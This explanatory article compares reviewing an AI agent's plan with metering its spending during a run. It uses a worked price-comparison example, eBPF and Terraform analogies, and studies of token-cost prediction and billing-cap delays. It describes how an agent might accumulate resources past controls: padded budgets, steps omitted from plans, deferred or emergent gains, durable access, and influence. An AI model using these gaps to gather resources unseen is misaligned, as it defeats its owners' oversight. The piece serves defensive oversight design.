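# Reviewing an AI plan before execution versus metering its resource use during execution

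## Plans, budgets and the ways an agent can accumulate resources

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI that can make plans, adapt over tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment "with little to no human oversight". Its examples of interaction are creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents. Most such actions require resources. An agent that runs a website needs servers, a way to pay for them, an account with the hosting company, and permission to change settings there. It may finish with more of these than the job required.

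The two main ways to prevent an agent from accumulating resources are plan review and metering. A plan is written before execution and lists the steps an agent will take and the amount of each resource they need. These amounts are the plan's stated budget. In plan review, a person or program checks the plan before the agent carries out any step. Metering means measuring resource use while the agent runs and acting when it reaches a limit.

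Take an invented case. An agent has $500 a month to run a price-comparison service, and it submits this plan:

| Item | First month | Each later month of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers at $60 each | $120 | $120 |
| Paid data requests | $200 | $200 |
| Domain name, for one year | $12 | $0 |
| Stated budget | $332 | $320 |
| Unallocated | $168 | $180 |

The agent may spend $168 more than its plan accounts for, and nobody has decided what that money is for.

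Agents can already make purchases like these. Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts and protects websites, announced in April that an agent can open an account there for its user, start a paid subscription and register a domain. The agent also receives an API token, a string of characters that lets a program use the account. The user must accept the terms of service and may have to approve some steps. Stripe, the payments company that designed the system with Cloudflare, sets a default limit of $100 a month on what the agent can spend with any one provider. If the invented agent bought everything this way, its purchases from the server host ($120) and the data seller ($200) would both exceed the default limit, and its owner would have to raise it. The default doesn't cap total spending, so an agent with ten providers could spend $1,000 a month.

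### Reviewing a plan and metering a run

A reviewer of the price-comparison plan has the list and whatever explanation comes with it. The reviewer can ask whether the site needs two servers, or why the owner should grant $500 when the steps add up to $332. Objections are easy to act on at this stage because the agent hasn't bought anything yet. But the reviewer is judging a description before the agent acts, so the review won't cover a third server that the agent rents if traffic rises in the second week.

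A meter measures the resources an agent actually takes. It needs a counter, a limit, and an action triggered at the limit, such as blocking a purchase or messaging a person. The third server would appear on the bill, but it would bring the month's total to only $392, so a $500 spending cap would not block it. A cap of exactly $332 would block the server, but it would also interrupt the service the first time the data seller raised its prices.

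In AI safety, the idea of separating planning, evaluation and execution comes largely from two blog posts. David Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022) proposed separating three jobs: learning a model of the world, planning against that model, and acting in real time. Before deployment, stakeholders would receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world was heading without it, then decide whether to go ahead by something like a weighted vote. In 2024 Dalrymple described the draft as largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA that keeps the same general architecture. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (February 2023) gave a looser version in which generative models propose plans, critics help people choose among them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan within schedules and budgets.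 Drexler's 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds oversight as a fourth role, in which AI systems track budgets and milestones and report to humans. Plan review corresponds to the step where people choose a plan, and metering to part of oversight.

Drexler offers budgets as an answer to power-seeking: a bounded task comes with limits on time and money, whereas an open-ended goal may motivate secret plans to gain power. He says little in the post about how to set the right budget. One commenter objected that such an organisation would put immense optimisation pressure on getting a larger budget, which is a familiar problem in human organisations too. If the system that writes the plan does better with more money, the stated budget may already include more than the task needs, and a reviewer who only checks that spending matches the plan will miss the excess.

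The errors that researchers have measured so far are mostly underestimates. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading models at the start of a task how many tokens they would use in total. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. On both tasks in this pilot, a box-pushing puzzle and a multi-step search for information, all five models guessed too low more often than too high. In the main experiment, the models re-estimated the remaining cost at every turn across four environments, and the same bias appeared in all twenty pairings of model and environment. An agent's honest estimate may therefore well be too small, in which case the run will need more than the reviewer approved. However, the models gained nothing from a higher estimate, so the result tells us little about an agent that benefits from a generous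 budget.

### Why the surplus matters

For an owner, $168 of unplanned spending is a nuisance. Safety writers have a larger worry, which goes back to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008). The paper argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including one to acquire resources. A drive in this sense is a tendency that is present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

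Most goals need physical and computational resources, and more resources usually allow a better result, so a system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal will tend to pick actions that bring in more. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Computing power improves its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so acquiring both becomes a subgoal even though the goal mentions neither. The robot also has reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer. By the same logic, the price-comparison agent has a use for almost any number of servers, since each one keeps its prices a little more up to date.

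In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that a tendency to seek resources depends on design choices and on how people structure tasks, rather than following from high capability. The case for controls doesn't depend on whether he is right, because an agent without that tendency can still leave servers running, keys active and subscriptions renewing if its plan has no step for turning them off.

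### Flow and stock

Accumulation is an increase in what an agent holds, can use or can influence, as opposed to what it uses up. To measure it one has to keep flows apart from stocks. A flow is an amount used per period, such as dollars a month. A stock is an amount held at a moment, such as servers running at noon on Friday. The two are linked by simple bookkeeping:

stock at the end = stock at the start + amount acquired − amount used up or given back

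A limit on the flow therefore limits how fast a stock can grow, but not how large it can eventually become. Suppose the price-comparison agent spends its unallocated money on non-expiring prepaid credit with the server host. It adds $168 in the first month and $180 in each of the next eleven. After a year it holds $2,148 in credit, without having spent more than the allowed $500 in any month. If the credit expired at the end of each month, the same payments would not accumulate.

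A limit on how much an agent can hold at one time doesn't limit how much it spends over time. With a quota of two servers, for example, the agent could delete and replace both every hour and run up charges each time.

Some measures combine how much an agent holds with how long it holds it. Lin and colleagues built Warehouse, a simulated supply chain in which an agent manages inventory for 24 weeks under limits on money, time and storage. They count storage in item-weeks, so ten items held for three weeks use thirty item-weeks. Holding items therefore counts against the agent's limits, as buying them does. An ordinary spending cap doesn't capture holding unless the agent is charged for storage.

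### Five kinds of accumulation

The simplest kind is consuming more than the task needs. The agent might refresh every price each minute when an hourly refresh would serve shoppers as well, and spend the spare $168 on the extra data requests. This is strictly waste, since a data request is used up once the seller answers it. It still counts as accumulation because heavy use tends to secure a larger budget later. An owner who sets next month's budget from last month's bill will allocate $500 to a service that could run on $320.

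Durable assets are money, servers or data that remain after the agent has paid for them. The prepaid credit is one example. Data is easier to overlook because the plan already includes its purchase. The agent buys $200 of price data a month to show today's prices, and if it keeps every answer, after a year it has a price history that might be worth selling. Its spending matches the plan exactly, but the plan doesn't mention this archive.

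An agent also gains access through accounts and permissions. To rent its two servers, the price-comparison agent needs a key from the host. If that key can also create more keys or start servers in other regions, the agent gains those abilities too, and a spending meter won't register them because they cost nothing to acquire. The Singapore Consensus puts "least privilege", the rule that an agent should get only the permissions its task requires, first among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Access also tends to last longer than the agent needs it, because a key usually works until it expires or someone revokes it.

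A commitment is a step taken now that creates a cost, a right or a gain later. Say the host offers servers at $45 a month, instead of $60, to customers who sign for a year, and the agent signs for two servers. Its monthly server bill falls from $120 to $90, which looks like good management, but the owner now owes $1,080 over the year for machines that the service may not need by the spring. The agent also has the use of two servers for twelve months, regardless of the outcome of the next plan review. Borrowing is another commitment. In Warehouse, an agent can draw credit, which gives it more cash at once but, as Lin and colleagues note, creates pressure to repay later.

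The last kind is influence, meaning other people's reliance or trust. Suppose small shops start setting their own prices from the comparison site, and a few connect their tills to it directly. The agent holds no more money, machines or permissions than before. Yet its owner would find it harder to switch the agent off, and an error in its prices would spread to businesses that never agreed to depend on it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes the idea of "passive" loss of control from the International AI Safety Report. In this kind of loss, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or strong trust in the systems' decisions. The assessment then sets that route aside and concentrates on systems that actively seek power. Influence is probably the hardest of the five to limit, since it has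 no natural unit and no provider bills for it.

### Gains that arrive late and gains that no plan lists

Any of these, apart from plain overconsumption, can also come about in a way that puts it out of reach of both controls.

Deferred acquisition is a gain that an agent sets up during a run but receives after both the review and the metering have ended. For example, if a price-comparison agent signs a referral agreement in March under which shops pay it commission from July, a meter that stops at the end of March records none of that income.

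Emergent acquisition occurs when an agent gains resources that are not listed in any step of a plan, either during execution or through the sum of many actions. For example, an agent checking prices at three hundred shops might open a free account at each one. Each sign-up is a trivial part of looking up a price, but the agent ends up with three hundred accounts that no reviewer saw listed.

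## Checking a plan's resource needs before it runs

A reviewer can't total the resources a plan needs if the plan is too vague. "Keep the prices fresh" could mean buying data once a week or once a minute. Plan review therefore starts by breaking the plan into single actions, each listed with the resources it uses and the conditions under which it runs or repeats. The reviewer or a program then lists the amounts, calculates the most the whole plan could use, and compares that with the budget. Finally, the owner approves the plan, rejects it, or sends it back for changes.

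A plan can fail because of its structure, regardless of the amounts it specifies. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an agent that turned each main step of a written plan into exactly one action. One task was to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both trades in a single step, so the agent skipped one of them, and it never got the task right unless a person had edited the plan first.

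Suppose the price-comparison agent submits a more detailed plan for its first month. It will buy its $200 of price data in four weekly batches of $50. If a batch arrives incomplete, the agent may buy it again, and the seller charges for both purchases. If traffic is low, the agent buys nothing else. If traffic is higher, it pays $25 for a caching service, which stores copies of pages to reduce the load on the servers. If traffic is very high, it instead rents a third server for $60. If every batch arrives complete and traffic is low, the month's bill is $332, as before.

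### The worst-case bound

Write U(A) for the most that a step or group of steps A can cost. Three rules are enough to work out U for a whole plan:

U(A, then B) = U(A) + U(B)

U(either A or B) = the larger of U(A) and U(B)

U(up to n attempts at A) = n × U(A)

The rules work because any run follows one path through the plan. Its total resource use is the sum of what each step on that path uses. At a branch, the run takes only one option, which uses no more than the most resource-intensive option would. A repeated step A uses at most U(A) each time. The number n has to include the first attempt, so a setting of "three retries" means n = 4.

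| Step | Price | Rule | Most it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the domain | $12 | Once | $12 |
| Rent two servers | $120 | Once | $120 |
| Buy four weekly batches of data | $50 each | Up to two attempts per batch | $400 |
| Respond to traffic | $0, $25 or $60 | Dearest branch | $60 |
| Whole plan | | Add | $592 |

The plan could therefore overrun its $500 budget by $92, although an ordinary month costs $332. Rejecting it outright would be excessive, so the reviewer could send it back and suggest allowing two repeat purchases in the whole month instead of one per batch. The data would then cost at most $200 + $100 = $300, and the most the whole plan could cost would fall to $492.

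If the data step instead says "buy the batch again until it is complete", there is no largest n, so U for that step is infinite. The whole plan then has no upper bound, whether the other steps add $12 or $120. The agent would probably need only one or two attempts, but the plan doesn't guarantee that, and a seller with a broken system could keep charging for incomplete batches. Any limit on the loop's attempts, hours or dollars makes the bound finite again, as long as something enforces the limit during the run.

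A plan can pass this test and still budget too much. If the owner grants the full $492, the agent has $160 to spare in every ordinary month, nearly as much as the $168 left unallocated in the original plan. The owner would do better to grant $332 outright and release the other $160 only for a repeat purchase or a busy month.

Money is the easy case because spending only goes up. Servers come and go, so the reviewer needs two figures for each step: the peak number of extra servers during it, P, and the net change it leaves behind, L. For two steps in a row,

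P(A, then B) = the larger of P(A) and L(A) + P(B)

L(A, then B) = L(A) + L(B)

Suppose the agent moves its site to two newer servers and then deletes the old pair. Renting gives P = 2 and L = 2, and deleting gives P = 0 and L = −2. The whole move temporarily needs two extra servers but doesn't increase the final number. If the plan omits the deletion, L stays at 2, and the agent keeps two servers it doesn't need. For permissions, a reviewer has to collect every one that any branch requires, even a branch that will probably never run, and compare the full set with what the owner is willing to grant.

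### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux has checked programs in roughly this way since 2014. Its eBPF facility lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. A mistake in one of these programs can crash the machine, so the kernel's verifier examines each program before it runs.

*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the verifier worked in a kernel version released in January 2024. The verifier first maps out the jumps in the program, and rejects the program if some instructions can never run or if it contains a loop that the verifier can't show will end. (The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes a stricter first step that disallows all loops.) Next, the verifier simulates the program along every feasible path. The program's input isn't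 available yet, so it tracks the range in which each value must lie. If a branch could go either way, it follows both.

Following every path could take forever, so the verifier stops after a fixed number of instructions and rejects any program it hasn't yet shown to terminate. *SafeBPF* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the limit as one million instructions for privileged users and 4,096 for everyone else. The limit applies to the verifier's total work across all branches, so a program with many branches can fail even if each path through it is short.

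The verifier also checks that, before a program exits, it releases all the memory it allocated, every lock it took, and every reference it holds to kernel objects. In the notation above, this means L = 0 on every path. Few agents' plans could meet this standard. For example, a website still needs its servers after the agent has set it up. But an owner could require L = 0 for everything except a short list of things to keep.

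No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, so a checker that never approves an endless program must also reject some harmless ones. The verifier also rejects safe programs for more ordinary reasons. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte space. The first record takes up 0 to 800 bytes, and the program limits the second to whatever space remains, so the total can't exceed 800. But the verifier tracks the two sizes separately, gives each a range of 0 to 800, adds the maximums to get 1,600, and rejects the program.

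A plan reviewer can make the same mistake. If the price-comparison agent splits $200 between two data sellers, either one might receive the whole $200, so a reviewer who bounds the two payments separately will calculate a maximum total of $400 instead of $200. The reviewer can avoid this by including the constraint that the payments add up to $200, which links the amounts as the limit of two repeat purchases a month did.

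Branches that can never run also cause false rejections. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) reports a test of five safe programs, each with an unsafe operation on such a branch. The standard verifier rejected all five, while a modified verifier that recognises impossible branches accepted them. In a wider test, the two verifiers gave the same verdict on all 5,563 program configurations.

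These rejections take up a lot of programmers' time. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, searched the histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that programmers had made only because the verifier had rejected a safe program. In 27 of them, the programmers split the program up or simplified it to get under the verifier's limits. The design of BMC, a program that speeds up a data cache, needed only two parts, but its developers had to divide it into seven. According to *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), developers also have to find the cause of a rejection by hand, because the error message names the instruction where checking stopped and the actual fault lies earlier. When a reviewer sends back an agent's plan, "you may buy every batch twice" is likewise more useful than "over budget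 by $92" because it identifies the cause.

Developers can attach a safety proof to a safe program that the kernel would otherwise reject. The kernel then only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. Cai and colleagues report that two such projects have got thousands of previously rejected programs accepted. An agent could similarly submit a proof that its plan stays within budget. But the checking has to be sound. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in one existing proof checker and showed that an attacker could forge a proof to get an unsafe program accepted. Their replacement, Keel, is formally proved to accept only valid proofs.

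Rex, the system that Jia and colleagues built, drops the verifier and does some of its checks before the program runs and the rest during the run. Programmers write in a restricted form of the language Rust, and its compiler checks in advance that the program uses memory and data types correctly. During the run, a watchdog timer stops any program that runs too long, so nobody has to prove beforehand that a loop will end. Rex computes the program's maximum use of the stack, a small, fixed area of working memory, in advance if the program's structure allows, and otherwise measures it as the program runs.

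A program stopped halfway may still be holding locks or other resources. Rex records what each program has acquired so that it can release everything after a forced stop. An agent's owner would need a similar record, because blocking the agent's next purchase doesn't cancel the servers it has already rented.

Lim, Han and colleagues object that Rex only shifts trust from the verifier to the Rust compiler and its tools, about 1.6 million lines of code. They would keep the verifier and also confine each program to its own area of memory while it runs, which slowed their main benchmarks by at most 4%. The two groups disagree about what should check a program in advance, but both think advance checks need support while the program runs. If short programs in a fixed instruction set need that support, an agent's plan probably needs it more, because many of its steps are instructions to a language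 model that will decide the details later.

### Previews of cloud infrastructure

Cloud engineers review plans in a way that is closer to what an agent would need, since the plans deal with servers and access rights. In HashiCorp's widely used tool Terraform, the user describes the resources that should exist. Terraform compares this description with its record of existing resources and previews everything it would create, change or destroy. The user can save the preview and have Terraform carry out exactly those changes. If another operation has altered the recorded resources in the meantime, Terraform rejects the saved preview as stale, which protects against approving a plan for a situation that no longer exists.

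A program can test the preview too. Terraform exports it as structured data, and policy tools such as Open Policy Agent or HashiCorp's Sentinel compare it with written rules. The price-comparison agent's owner might allow at most two servers, only the $60 model, and no key that can create other keys. An organisation can set Sentinel to print a warning and continue when a change breaks a rule, to block the change unless an authorised person overrides the rule, or to block it without exception.

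The preview can't show some details, such as a new server's address, until the cloud provider creates the resource, so Terraform marks them as known only afterwards. A bigger gap for budgeting is that many services charge by use, and the preview shows that a database will exist but not how many queries it will handle. Automatic scaling can also lead a rule to underestimate the cost. Suppose the agent asks for a group of servers that starts with two and may grow to ten, at $60 a month each. A rule based on the starting number would calculate $120 a month, but the cost could reach $600. A rule that checks each change separately can also miss growth over many changes. If the policy forbids adding more than two servers in any single change, an agent that adds two every day will pass each time and have added sixty after a month.

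### How well agents predict their own costs

The worst-case bound is only as accurate as the figures for each step. Server prices are on the host's price list, but the agent's token use is much harder to estimate in advance, and the price-comparison plan doesn't include it.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of coding agents' predictions. Eight models each attempted 500 programming tasks from real software projects, four times per task. For the same model on the same task, the run that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest on average, and 30 times as many at the extreme. Using more tokens didn't reliably help. Accuracy rose a little from the run with the fewest tokens to the next and then levelled off, and in the runs with high token use the agents tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly.

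The researchers also had each model inspect the tasks and predict its token use without attempting a solution. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. All eight models underestimated their use, the same bias that Lin and colleagues found in other settings. For most models, the prediction took less than half as many tokens as the task, but two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task.

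Human judgement is a weak substitute. The tasks came with experts' estimates of how long a professional would need, and Bai and colleagues found that these were only modestly related to the number of tokens the agents used. Of the tasks that experts put at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task of over an hour. A reviewer who expects a small job to use few tokens will sometimes be wrong.

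Part of the difficulty is that steps aren't independent. An agent normally sends the model the whole history of its work with every call, so anything that an early step adds to the history makes all later calls longer. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, put this into a formula, and in terms of the worst-case bound it changes the rule for adding two steps:

U(A, then B) = U(A) + U(B) + (calls in B × tokens that A adds to the history)

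The last two quantities also have to be maximums. If looking up some prices adds 10,000 tokens and 30 more calls follow, those calls read an extra 300,000 tokens in total. Repeated attempts are worse because each call re-reads the history of every earlier attempt. If each attempt makes m calls and adds g tokens to the history, n attempts use m × g × n(n − 1)/2 tokens on top of n × U(A). With ten calls, 5,000 tokens and four attempts, that is also 300,000 extra tokens. Providers usually charge less for text the model has read before. Even so, in the one model whose costs Bai and colleagues broke down by type, re-reading old text was the largest expense.

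Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks with six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On 48 tasks that they repeated more often, they compared two ways of forecasting a range for the total cost. Before starting, agents gave ranges that should have contained the true cost 90% of the time but did so 52.7% of the time. Ranges from a forecasting program trained on earlier runs contained it 82.0% of the time, but were more than twice as wide. Once the agent had completed some calls, the program's ranges for the remaining cost contained the true figure 91.2% of the time.

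Across the whole study, the trained program's average error was 2.2% larger than the best rival method's before the run started, but 27.8% smaller after completed calls. Ouyang and colleagues got most of their improvement from information gathered during the run, which a reviewer who has to decide beforehand doesn't have.

A reviewer should ask for a token limit at which the run stops, since an agent's estimate may be far too high or too low on any given run. Padding the estimate instead doesn't work well. Doubling it would cover the typical spread between runs but not the extreme cases, and multiplying it by thirty would leave nearly every run with a large surplus.

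### How well people spot faulty plans

A program can do the arithmetic, but someone still has to judge whether the plan's steps make sense. The evidence that ordinary users judge this well is weak.

A study by He and colleagues had 248 people recruited online work through six everyday tasks with an agent, in a simulation where no real money moved. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three were faulty. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. Those who saw the plans unedited trusted the faulty ones about as often as the sound ones. The share who trusted a plan ranged from 81% to 97% for the sound plans and from 79% to 97% for the faulty ones.

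Those figures slightly overstate the participants' misjudgment, because a flawed plan can still work. When the task was to pay off a credit card, the agent got the right result more than 70% of the time despite the plan's flaws, so trusting the plan wasn't unreasonable. The currency task gives clearer evidence of misplaced trust. At least 80% of participants trusted the unedited plan, but the agent failed every time it used that plan.

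Letting people edit plans didn't solve the problem. It improved the currency plan slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, but made all three sound plans worse, lowering their scores from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model by now, and the participants had only a few pence at stake on each plan. A finance officer approving a real purchase would presumably check more carefully, but newer models probably write more convincing plans.

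In another experiment, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, showed 214 people AI-written plans for five writing tasks and the resulting drafts. They deliberately put a wrong step in one plan, left a necessary step out of another, and added irrelevant steps to a third. In the raw results, people judged the faulty plans less accurately than the sound ones. Some participants first had to answer a question about the plan, and those asked to identify an assumption behind a step did better than those asked to imagine a step failing. But neither group differed significantly in accuracy from people who got no question, and a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks reversed both results. Reviewers don't have much reason to adopt either question based on this study.

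Research on checking agents' finished work suggests that people also can't tell when they have checked enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often not in ways that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a redesigned display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. An owner shouldn't take a reviewer's confidence as evidence that a plan is sound.

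None of these studies asked people to compare a plan with a budget. People may do better when they can look up a price than when they have to judge an essay outline. Missing steps are likely to be hard to notice in either case, because people can't look up a step that isn't listed.

### What a reviewer can catch

Review works best on things that are large, written down and hard to undo. The one-year server contract, for example, lowers the monthly bill, so it would pass a check on monthly spending. A reviewer who asks for the full cost of every commitment sees $1,080 and can refuse before the agent signs. The reviewer can also see in the plan's list of requested permissions that a key can create further keys, and ask for a narrower one.

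The most obvious gap in reviewing a plan is that the plan may omit steps. For instance, a reviewer won't learn about the agent's price archive from a plan that doesn't mention it. A checklist can help if someone has thought to include the right questions, such as what the agent will still hold at the end and who will delete it.

Other gains depend on decisions that the plan leaves until later. "Choose a suitable host and rent two servers" may be a reasonable step, since prices change and the agent can compare them on the day. The reviewer can set a spending limit of $120 for it, but can't know what the agent will gain, because one host might give new customers $200 of free credit and another might pay commission for referrals.

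False figures are harder to deal with, especially if the agent does better with a larger budget. The worst-case bound only catches totals that are too high. If the agent lists its servers at $75 each instead of $60, the bound for the revised plan, which counts three servers, rises from $492 to $537 and the plan fails. At $62 each, the bound is $498 and the plan passes, with $4 of padding in an ordinary month. A reviewer can correct either figure from the host's price list, but has no similar reference for how many tokens the agent will need or how often a batch of data will have to be bought twice.

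## Spending caps and the delay before they act

If the price-comparison agent uses three times as many tokens as it predicted, the provider still counts and charges for all of them. But a spending cap can act only once those charges reach the billing system, and an agent can spend a lot of money in the meantime.

### The metering loop

Suppose the agent pays to use a language model that tidies up product names. Each call goes through up to five stages:

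1. The model answers the call and uses tokens.
2. The service reports the number of tokens to the provider's billing system.
3. The billing system multiplies the tokens by their price and adds the result to the month's total.
4. A program compares the total with the cap.
5. If the total has reached the cap, the program blocks further calls or shuts something down.

The agent can keep making calls until the fifth stage is complete.

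Reporting and pricing usually take longest. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, logs the launch of a server within minutes, but the cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in its billing data, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). The fourth stage adds to the delay because the comparison runs at intervals. AWS's older tool, AWS Budgets, updates up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, according to AWS guidance quoted by Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents. An owner can have the tool block new resources once spending passes a threshold, but it can't do so until the spending data arrives.

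The delay before a spending cap acts was tolerable when people launched servers by hand. InfoQ describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys, used them to call Claude models, and ran up $14,000 in one day. At that average rate, an eight-hour wait between updates costs about $4,700.

### How far spending can exceed the cap

The delay limits how much protection a cap can give. C is the cap, and r is the fastest rate at which the agent can spend. D is the longest time between a purchase and a block based on it taking effect, including the wait for the next comparison. W is the remaining cost of requests already under way when the block takes effect.

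Spending reaches C at some moment, and the block takes effect at most D later. In between, the agent can spend no more than r × D. The requests under way then finish and add at most W. So

final spending ≤ C + r × D + W

Suppose the price-comparison agent has a cap of $500, can spend up to $30 an hour, and may have $5 of requests under way. If the cap takes four hours to act, the final bill can reach $500 + $120 + $5 = $625. An owner who can't afford more than $500 should set the cap at $375.

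This correction doesn't always work. With a 24-hour delay and nothing under way, an agent that can spend more than $20.83 an hour could spend over $500 before the first charge shows up, so even a cap of zero might not keep it within budget. With a five-minute delay, the correction can protect the same budget at spending rates up to $6,000 an hour. An owner who can't shorten the delay has to limit how fast the agent can spend.

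The formula also assumes that charges end once the block takes effect and the last requests finish. But if the block only prevents new purchases, rented servers continue to cost money. If they cost s per day and run for another T days, the owner has to add s × T to the result. The agent's two servers cost $4 a day together, so 20 more days would add $80.

The rate r can be very high. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from the AI Risk and Resilience report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the loop disrupted live business transactions.

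No attacker was involved. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that a global financial-services provider used the agent to reconcile anomalies in a ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, its formatting tool failed on the record, and the agent kept trying to correct the problem.

The calls cost roughly $3.30 each, and the agent was spending at least $50,000 an hour. A cap with a one-hour delay would have taken effect after the loop had ended. With a five-minute delay, the agent would have overshot the cap by about $4,200. A limit on attempts, like the one a reviewer needs for the worst-case bound, would have cost less. If each attempt took ten calls, stopping after ten attempts would have cost about $330.

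Thieves have run up charges even faster. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports on a supplier that provided stolen keys to Jet Night, a service that resells access to AI models. The supplier made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

A low rate of spending can do more damage than a high one if the delay is long enough. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on a coding project that used Claude, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. That averages roughly $500 an hour, a hundredth of the accounting agent's rate, but the total was 36 times as large.

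| Case | Average spending per hour | Overshoot with a 5-minute delay | Overshoot with a one-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's coding project | $500 | $42 | $500 |
| The agency's stolen keys | $580 | $49 | $580 |
| Accounting agent | $50,000 | $4,200 | $50,000 |
| Keys supplied to Jet Night | $125,000 | $10,400 | $125,000 |

These are averages, and the bound needs the highest rate, so the true overshoot could be larger.

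### Alerts and automatic top-ups

An alert goes through the same first four stages as a cap but then only sends a message, so D also includes the time until somebody reads the message, works out what is wrong and stops the agent. Heaton (2026), in *A billing alert is not a spending limit*, gives the example of an email that arrives at midnight on a Saturday and goes unread until Monday. If somebody reads it 33 hours after it arrives, an agent spending $500 an hour will have spent another $16,500.

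Heaton describes a cap as a choice between two failures, stopping the service or letting the bill grow. An experiment should stop, but an online shop on its busiest day probably shouldn't. The shop's owner may do better with an alert that reaches several people outside office hours. Google also offers a tool that flags unusual daily costs, but a person still has to decide what to do.

Prepaid credit can work as a cap, since the agent can't spend money that isn't in the account. Automatic top-up removes that protection. *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an agent that kept reviewing the same data while Albergotti, its owner, was travelling. Albergotti had never limited the number of top-ups, so OpenAI charged the card $5 each time the credit ran low, more than 20 times on some days, for a total of just under $500. With a starting balance B and at most n top-ups of size a,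 an agent can spend at most B + n × a.

### AWS spend limits

Until 2026, customers of the largest cloud companies who wanted a real cap mostly had to build one themselves. AWS announced its own spend limits in September, and according to Heaton it was still releasing them to a limited number of customers in October.

A spend limit is the most a customer will pay per month, before tax, for one project. A customer can set limits on up to ten projects. AWS sends a notification at 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit, and another when the project is on course to reach the limit within ten days. At the limit, AWS pauses the project and stops all its resources. AWS keeps the data but deletes it if the customer takes no action for 90 days. The customer has to raise the limit to restart the project.

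The smallest limit a customer can choose is $20 or AWS's conservative estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. AWS bases the estimate on spending so far that month, the resources now running and the previous month's activity. The minimum is meant to keep normal variation in spending from triggering a disruptive shutdown. But heavy spending by an agent in March can raise the minimum for April. If the estimate is high because many resources are running, the owner has to stop some of them before choosing a lower limit.

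Customers can also turn on three earlier controls. About seven days before the project would reach its limit, AWS stops new resources from launching. About five days before, it pauses idle resources. About four days before, it pauses the most expensive resources among five services, including servers, databases and AI models.

At a steady $20 a day, the price-comparison agent would reach a $500 limit on day 25. AWS would block new resources around day 18, when the agent has spent $360. It would pause idle resources around day 20, at $400, and the most expensive ones around day 21, at $420, unless the earlier steps had already slowed the spending.

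A sudden burst of spending leaves no time for these steps. If an agent spends $500 in an hour, no forecast could have warned seven days ahead that it would reach its limit. The controls can still act once the charges arrive, but by then the ordinary limit should be acting too.

The second control is unusual because it deals with the resources an agent holds. AWS treats a standard server as idle if, over 14 days, its processor never goes above 5% of capacity and it handles less than 5 megabytes of network traffic a day. A third server that the agent rented for a busy week and then forgot would meet that definition. But even with that server, the agent's spending isn't on course to reach $500, so the control never starts and the server keeps running.

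Pausing a resource doesn't always end its charges. When AWS pauses an expensive server, it saves copies of the disks, deletes the server, and charges a small amount for storing the copies. When it pauses a database, it keeps charging for storage and for any disk speed reserved in advance. The database also restarts automatically after seven days, although AWS stops it again if the limit is still at risk. For AI models that run on reserved capacity, AWS can end the charges only by deleting the reservation. It also deletes any custom version of the model the customer had trained, so the customer has to train it again.

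AWS promises that a project's costs will stay within the limit, but gives no figure for the delay. When a customer reactivates a paused project, the new minimum includes any usage "that was not charged", which suggests that AWS may pay for some of the overshoot. That would protect the owner's money but wouldn't change how much computing the agent had obtained.

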